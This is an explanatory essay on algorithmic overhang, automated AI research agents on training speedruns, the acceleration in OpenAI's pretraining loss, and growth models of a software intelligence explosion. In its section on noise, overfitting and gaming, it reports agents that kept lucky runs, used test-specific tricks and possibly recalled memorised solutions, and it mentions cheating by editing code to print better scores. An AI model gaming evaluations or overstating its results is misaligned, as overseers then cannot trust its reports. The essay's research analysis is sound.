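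| Byrnes's core methods | Under 10 times | Gains already found since 2018 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Faster code and better data filtering belong to an algorithmic overhang as defined here, because they work with existing chips and data. Byrnes leaves both out of his factor of 10. Under the broader definition, his breakdown of the fall in GPT-2's training cost would give a factor of up to 100 over seven years. Amodei's much higher rate may also include some of these categories.

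Results also depend on whether the target or the budget is fixed. The speedrun and the GPT-2 comparison fix the target, so they measure how cheaply people can repeat an old result. A company with the largest computers wants a better result for the same money, and a lookup table or a stronger model to imitate may help little with that.

Even if everyone adopted the same definitions, they would still disagree about two questions. The first is whether a learning algorithm much better than today's can run on existing chips. Byrnes's view on this question is the main reason he expects a sudden takeoff despite his low figure for language models. The second is whether more compute makes new sets of techniques available, and how large those sets are.

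## What automated researchers have found so far

Having AI agents search for better training methods tests for an algorithmic overhang more directly than extrapolating from past progress does. Since 2025, several teams have given agents real training programs to improve, usually for models small enough that a test takes minutes.

The agent works in a loop. It reads the training code and the results of earlier attempts, proposes a change, edits the code and runs a small experiment. If the change helps, the agent keeps it and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. The last step, which many experiments leave out, is to test the changes the agent kept on a larger model.

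In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on three tasks. Their agents had separate specialties, such as architecture, optimization or data, and submitted 1,197 trials. No human chose, edited or repaired a trial after the search started.

| Task | Trials | Start | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss for a model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in 10 minutes | 900 | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 |
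| Highest benchmark score for nanochat within a fixed budget | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| Fastest training to 96% accuracy on a set of small photographs | 97 | 26.4 seconds | 25.1 seconds |

Only 45 trials produced an improvement. Another 592 ran properly but didn't help, and most of the rest crashed or broke a limit on time, size or accuracy. The failures were still useful, because every agent read a shared log of earlier trials before making its next proposal. In 200 trials on the first task, agents with the log lowered the loss by 0.73%, compared with 0.33% for agents without it.

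The large gain on nanochat came partly from engineering. One agent switched the attention layers from slow code to a faster version, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. The starting score came from a single run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The agents mostly combined known techniques, and Ning and colleagues report nothing as novel as the Transformer.

### Noise, overfitting and gaming

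METR's 2026 test on the NanoGPT speedrun shows most of the ways the loop can fail. METR gave each of six models up to five days and $10,000 to beat the March 2026 record of 85.6 seconds. The agents could run experiments on 32 H100 chips, and in most runs these experiments took 70–90% of the money.

All six agents appeared to make progress. When METR reran their solutions many times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because these agents had selected lucky runs. Trying many variants makes this mistake more likely, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650. If 650 changes have no effect and each is run once, the luckiest will still look about three standard deviations better than the original.

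After the reruns, Claude Opus 4.8 had cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR estimates, very roughly, that each 1% cut takes $2,500 of human labour, so $10,000 of work by human contestants would have cut the time by about 4%.

Some of the remaining gains suited only this one test. One trick was to stop training at the first measurement that reached the target loss, and another was to freeze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. In separate runs that started from a much older record, METR found that the models' training data had included later solutions, so the agents may have remembered improvements instead of discovering them.

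An agent can also cheat more crudely, for example by editing the program to print a better score. Ning and colleagues prevented this by measuring every result outside the code the agents could change.

### From repeating records to approaching them

In 2025, agents had trouble even repeating what people had already done. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the next one on eight H100 chips. Its score was the share of the speed-up it recovered:

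(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

If a record had fallen from 300 to 240 seconds and the agent reached 270, it recovered half.

The agents ran on four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some versions of a task they received hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a short paper describing the improvement. Even with detailed hints, they struggled to match the next record, mainly because of the engineering, since the hints supplied the ideas.

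The newest models do far better. Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, and published the results in August 2026 as *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. The table shows the best run for each of five models.

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap closed | Days of work |
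|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, slightly lower than the usual target of 3.28. With this margin, a program that only just met the usual target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

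Nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they tested those ideas. Weak models dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed it for a crash that their own bug had caused. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful kind of normalization this way. Strong models repeated borderline tests, removed old changes that no longer helped, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

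Prime Intellect gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, it also discovered that results from the same seed differ much less than results from different seeds. It could therefore detect small improvements with less compute by comparing two programs on one seed.

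None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training, whereas the human record holders had to find or adapt these methods first. Closing 82% of the gap therefore doesn't amount to doing 82% of the original research. The ranking of models is also noisy. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, and two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, about 8% of the gap.

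Other tests had weaker results. According to Prime Intellect, agents tested by the company Intology recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days on eight H100s. Four of the 77 official speedrun records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be real improvements, but none a deep idea. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

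It's unclear why the agents proposed so little that was new. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the cause is the contest or a real limit of the models. A general inability to have new ideas probably isn't the reason, since AI has found algorithms in theoretical computer science that experts had missed for decades. A contest that rewards every small gain does encourage tuning, but people entered the main speedrun under similar incentives, and in October Brunborg still cut its record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by changing the approach.

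### Gains outside the contests

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, worked on programs that Google already used at large scale. Language models proposed changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scored them, and the system built new versions from the highest-scoring ones. It made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so that calculation must have taken only about 5% of the training time.

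AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit for a forthcoming Google AI chip and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power. Some of its code was new, but these were engineering gains, because they made the same work more efficient without changing how a model learns. Ning and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve worked on algorithms and infrastructure, not on whole training recipes.

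Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) works on the training recipe itself. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes it as a loop of proposing, training and evaluating. Karpathy left an agent to tune a small version of nanochat for about two days, during which it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied these changes to a model twice as deep, a test that many experiments omit. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours (11%). Most of the changes were better settings or corrections of oversights in Karpathy's own code. The experiment shows that agents can find useful gains in a program that an expert has already tuned, and that these gains can hold under at least a modest increase in scale.

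AI companies run similar tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. According to Prime Intellect, in Anthropic's test an agent has to optimize a model on a machine without AI chips, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol one H100 for less than a day to work on the main speedrun. Tests with so little hardware can show that an agent is good at making small programs faster, but they show little about whether its ideas would improve a large model. Anthropic also asked its staff about Mythos Preview, and four of 18 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher if its supporting software were improved for three months.

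Agents can also improve the search itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days and kept the versions that did best on hidden tests. The agent found seven successive improvements, including a new search strategy and better ways to compress its notes. The gains carried over to four other sets of tasks, one of them in weather forecasting. The agent improved only the program around the language model, so the experiment doesn't show that such an agent can improve the model it runs on.

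### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

Public experiments can't show how much agents contribute inside the leading companies, which have far more compute and unreleased models. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 give some indirect evidence. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

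Cotra and colleagues fitted the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI's models took three and a quarter years after GPT-3.5 to improve by about 0.07, which takes five and a half months at the new rate. The probability that a typical prediction gives the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

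The exact ratio depends on a few models released since February and on a small sample of one company's code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest model, which is not yet public and has an even lower loss.

Reasoning training can be ruled out as a direct cause, because OpenAI measured the base models before that stage.

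### Why the loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that AI has sped up the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that extra labour from AI has already made research about twice as fast. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. METR's *Notes* summarize Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than double the productivity of the company's individual researchers.

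Doubling the pace of research would not be enough, however. If the loss falls in proportion to the research done, the rate would rise from 0.022 to 0.044 a year, leaving a factor of 3.5 unexplained. AI help is also a better explanation for models that came later in 2026 than for one finished in March. A large training run takes three or four months by most outside estimates, so the methods in the March model were largely settled in 2025, when coding agents were weaker.

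gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements. Around March 2026 it completed a base model codenamed Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated human research in one go, and then trained a few progressively larger models with compute it had not been able to use before. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but regards it as the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

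OpenAI's own figures give this account some support. Apart from GPT-4.5, its models showed no improvement in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released more than a year earlier, so the first part of the rapid fall brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. Averaged over the four years since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by about 0.047 a year, twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one.

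More compute probably explains part of the fall in loss, but not all of it. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At the new rate, OpenAI reduces loss by that much about every two months. Scale alone would have required an increase in size like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 five or six times a year, unless GPT-4.5 improved unusually little for its size.

Better training data is another possible explanation. Patel and Han found that, at small scale, newer data had contributed more than newer model designs. The choice of test also matters, because if OpenAI recently began to train its models on more code, or on code more like its own, the loss on its codebase would fall faster than the loss on other text. Comparing losses on several kinds of text would show whether this happened.

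These causes can all be at work together, but accumulated research explains the timing best. If that explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has applied the backlog and used up its spare compute. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, two years of stored research will no longer be enough to explain the decline.

If gw is right, OpenAI did have an algorithmic overhang in early 2026, but it consisted of known techniques that the company hadn't used because it lacked a working large training run to put them in. Their sudden effect would then not be evidence that many other techniques remain undiscovered, or that automated researchers are good at finding them. An overhang of this kind is limited to what people have already worked out, and companies whose pretraining never stalled may have used many of these techniques as they went along.

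### Indexes without a matching break

In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in reply to OpenAI's, and they also fall over time. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal to base a limit on AI development on it.

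Broader measures of ability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public models using METR's own index, MCI, which also shows no break.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on December 5, three METR researchers suggested a reason for the gap between loss and capability measures. Models may differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. Loss measures single predictions, whereas many benchmarks let a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For instance, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's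 index. An index could therefore rise steadily even if most of the gain came from better use of long answers until 2025 and more of it came from better base models in 2026.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. If it is correct, the faster fall in loss is real but has not made models improve seven times as fast at the tasks people care about. The different scales may also explain part of the apparent conflict, since equal steps in loss need not correspond to equal steps on an index.

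Nathan Lambert, who helped name RLVR, thinks that automation speeds up engineering more than it changes what models are. The public experiments fit this view well. Agents have found faster code, better settings and useful combinations of published techniques, but in the tests described here they have not found a new way for models to learn. The best evidence against Lambert would be proof that research done by AI caused most of the fall in OpenAI's loss, but its effect can't be separated from that of the backlog using the figures published so far. Even if Lambert is right, engineering gains matter, because a company that trains the same design more cheaply can train a larger model or run more experiments.

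## How fast automated researchers could use up the stock

Each improvement that automated researchers find lets the same chips run more researchers, because a more efficient model needs less computation for the same work. But it also makes the next improvement harder to find, because researchers tend to take the easy ones first. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is.

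### The standard growth model

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research input, such as the number of researchers. In the usual model, which comes from the economics of growth,

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

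Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) used this threshold in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to ask whether automated research would lead to self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone.

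Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it, which is 0.89 times as long if r is 1.2 and 1.19 times as long if r is 0.8.

| Total gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 18 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| 1,024× (ten doublings) | 38 months | 60 months | 148 months |
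| A trillion times | 54 months | 20 years | 2,600 years |

If the stock of techniques is finite, progress eventually stops whatever the value of r. If only a factor of 10 remains, automated researchers use it up in about two years in all three cases, so r hardly matters. But r makes a large difference if a factor of a trillion remains, which is the middle of Forethought's range. In practice, r would probably fall as the stock ran low, so progress would slow before it stopped.

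Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to allow for such a limit. They guess that there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

The model also sets no minimum time for a doubling. With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only 55 months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such runaway growth is possible only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If each round takes a fixed time, growth can be very fast but never infinite. With r at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about two months, less than the three or four months a large training run takes today. To keep that pace, automated researchers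 would have to shorten their training runs or find improvements that don't need a new run.

### Estimating r from past progress

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. This gives a way to estimate r:

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input).

If efficiency grows 3× a year and research input grows 2.5×, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of r, with central values from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

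According to Epoch AI, several of these estimates are too low because they assume that efficiency grows 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, r in the example rises to 2.5. The measured growth rate can also be too high for this calculation, because some techniques are scale-dependent, so part of the gain comes from larger computers and would not occur on fixed hardware. If a third of the logarithmic gain in the example came only from later growth in compute, r would be 0.8 instead of 1.2, and ten doublings would take 148 months instead of 38.

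Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this bias exists but thinks it is small in the figures AI companies use. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the bias, it should run the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain that matters for a software intelligence explosion is 2.5-fold.

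In this example the correction lowers r by about a quarter, enough to turn 1.2 into 0.9. But Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. If compute triples every year, it grows by only about a third in three months, and the bias would be roughly a quarter as large. He asks companies to publish the data for this calculation, including how well their new methods do with the previous model's compute.

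His reply works better for the companies' private figures than for published estimates, many of which compare methods a decade apart. He also assumes that researchers would have found the same techniques without more compute. If larger training runs make new techniques discoverable, as Forethought has suggested, some of the discoveries depended on growing compute, and even a measurement every three months would count them in full.

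### Capability and efficiency

In the standard model, research is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly and then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks but can't do more work in total. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, so each has its own value of r, which must be above 1.

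Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of about 2.5× a year by laboratory staff growth of about 2.4×, which gives 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person, based on how working hours are split between short and long tasks. That estimate depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

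Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input.

| | Central estimate of r | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. Knowing its rate of progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

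The central estimate for efficiency is a weighted average of four sources that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models, though distillation may explain much of that fall. A sixth goes to the part of past progress that did not depend on scale, which was only a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. Without this scale-independent progress, the estimate would be 1.26 instead of 1.07.

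Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also does not separately model AI with better research judgement than any person, and it assumes that some tasks will always need people.

### The limit set by experiments

In Tadepalli's model, compute is used only to run the automated researchers, but they would also need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. A company that divided its spending this way could not afford even one full-size experiment for each full-size training run.

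The company could run about 333 experiments, each using a thousandth of the compute of its largest training run. If that run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, each experiment would still use about as much compute as DeepMind used to train Gopher. A million automated researchers would have to share these experiments, about 3,000 to each, and would need some of them to check that earlier results were not luck. Better algorithms don't obviously help, because they let the company learn more from the same experiment but also improve the full-size model, so the experiment gets no closer to the frontier.

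How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. If it is below 1, the available compute limits research, however many researchers there are. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and the number of researchers grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. With σ at 2, research input grows about 30-fold. With σ at 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of extra researchers would double it.

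When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, because the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. But the models that researchers wanted to improve were growing too. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw compute, they got −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

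Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and for lack of better data the researchers assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training in every year. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. If companies did replace experiments with labour, the data could not show it.

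People who expect labour to overcome the limit have several replies:

- **Smaller experiments.** If researchers can predict large-scale results from runs a hundred-thousandth of full size instead of a thousandth, the same compute pays for 100 times as many. Davidson has made this argument, though some techniques show their benefit only in large models. Josephson thinks the speed of takeoff will depend on how easily AI can find those.
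- **Better judgement.** A researcher who can tell in advance which ideas will fail needs fewer tests. If one idea in 50 works and better judgement raises that to one in ten, the same number of experiments yields five times as many discoveries.
- **Fewer bugs.** A mistake in the code can waste a whole run or make a good idea look bad, as it did for the weaker agents in Prime Intellect's tests.

Smaller experiments, better judgement about which ideas to test, and code with fewer bugs can all save a great deal of compute at first. The savings from judgement and code are limited, because they stop growing once researchers test only ideas that work and their code has no bugs. Smaller experiments could save more, if they predict results at larger scale well enough.

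Training compute may be a separate bottleneck. If most efficiency gains come from running a few techniques at larger scale, even researchers with perfect judgement about experiments would still need that scale. Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees possible ways around this, such as techniques that help equally at every size, or better training tasks for reinforcement learning. But he suspects that large gains of this kind are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

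Whitfill has since left the question open in a July 2026 note for METR, written with Tom Cunningham. They considered data, training compute, experiments and compute to run automated researchers as possible bottlenecks. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

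### Naam's case and the evidence from Anthropic

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that link is too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, the present one would be at 0.1 to 0.2. A 1% improvement would then lead to a further 0.1% to 0.2%, which would lead to a smaller one, and so on, for a total of 1.11% to 1.25%.

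Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's supporting arguments. AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, because the standard model already includes them. With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, β is 0.83, so ideas get much harder to find and progress still accelerates. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is a better argument against one, since it compares the two effects. But the loop is weak today partly because people still do much of the research, and it should strengthen as AI takes over more of their work.

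The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the comparison of old and new training data with Jerry Han, expects automated researchers to use up the stock quickly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to excellent within a few years, because both have measures of success that a computer can check. In AI research, one such measure is the loss. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel answered that general improvements show up on many measures at once, including some that are hard to game, such as how fast a model masters a new video game. Training experiments usually need far more compute than proofs, however, which weakens the comparison with mathematics.

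The strongest answer to Naam is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

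This is direct evidence against Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating, which he made five weeks earlier without access to the same data. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The estimated doubling ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reasoning training could be one of them. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

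Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, r could still be below 1, because research speeds up while AI is taking over tasks from people, whatever r is. Diminishing returns may become visible only later. In the worked example, after three doublings with fully automated research, progress would be 41% faster than at the start if r is 1.2 and 41% slower if r is 0.8. Those two speeds differ by a factor of 2.4, less than the factor of 2.6 between the ends of METR's range.
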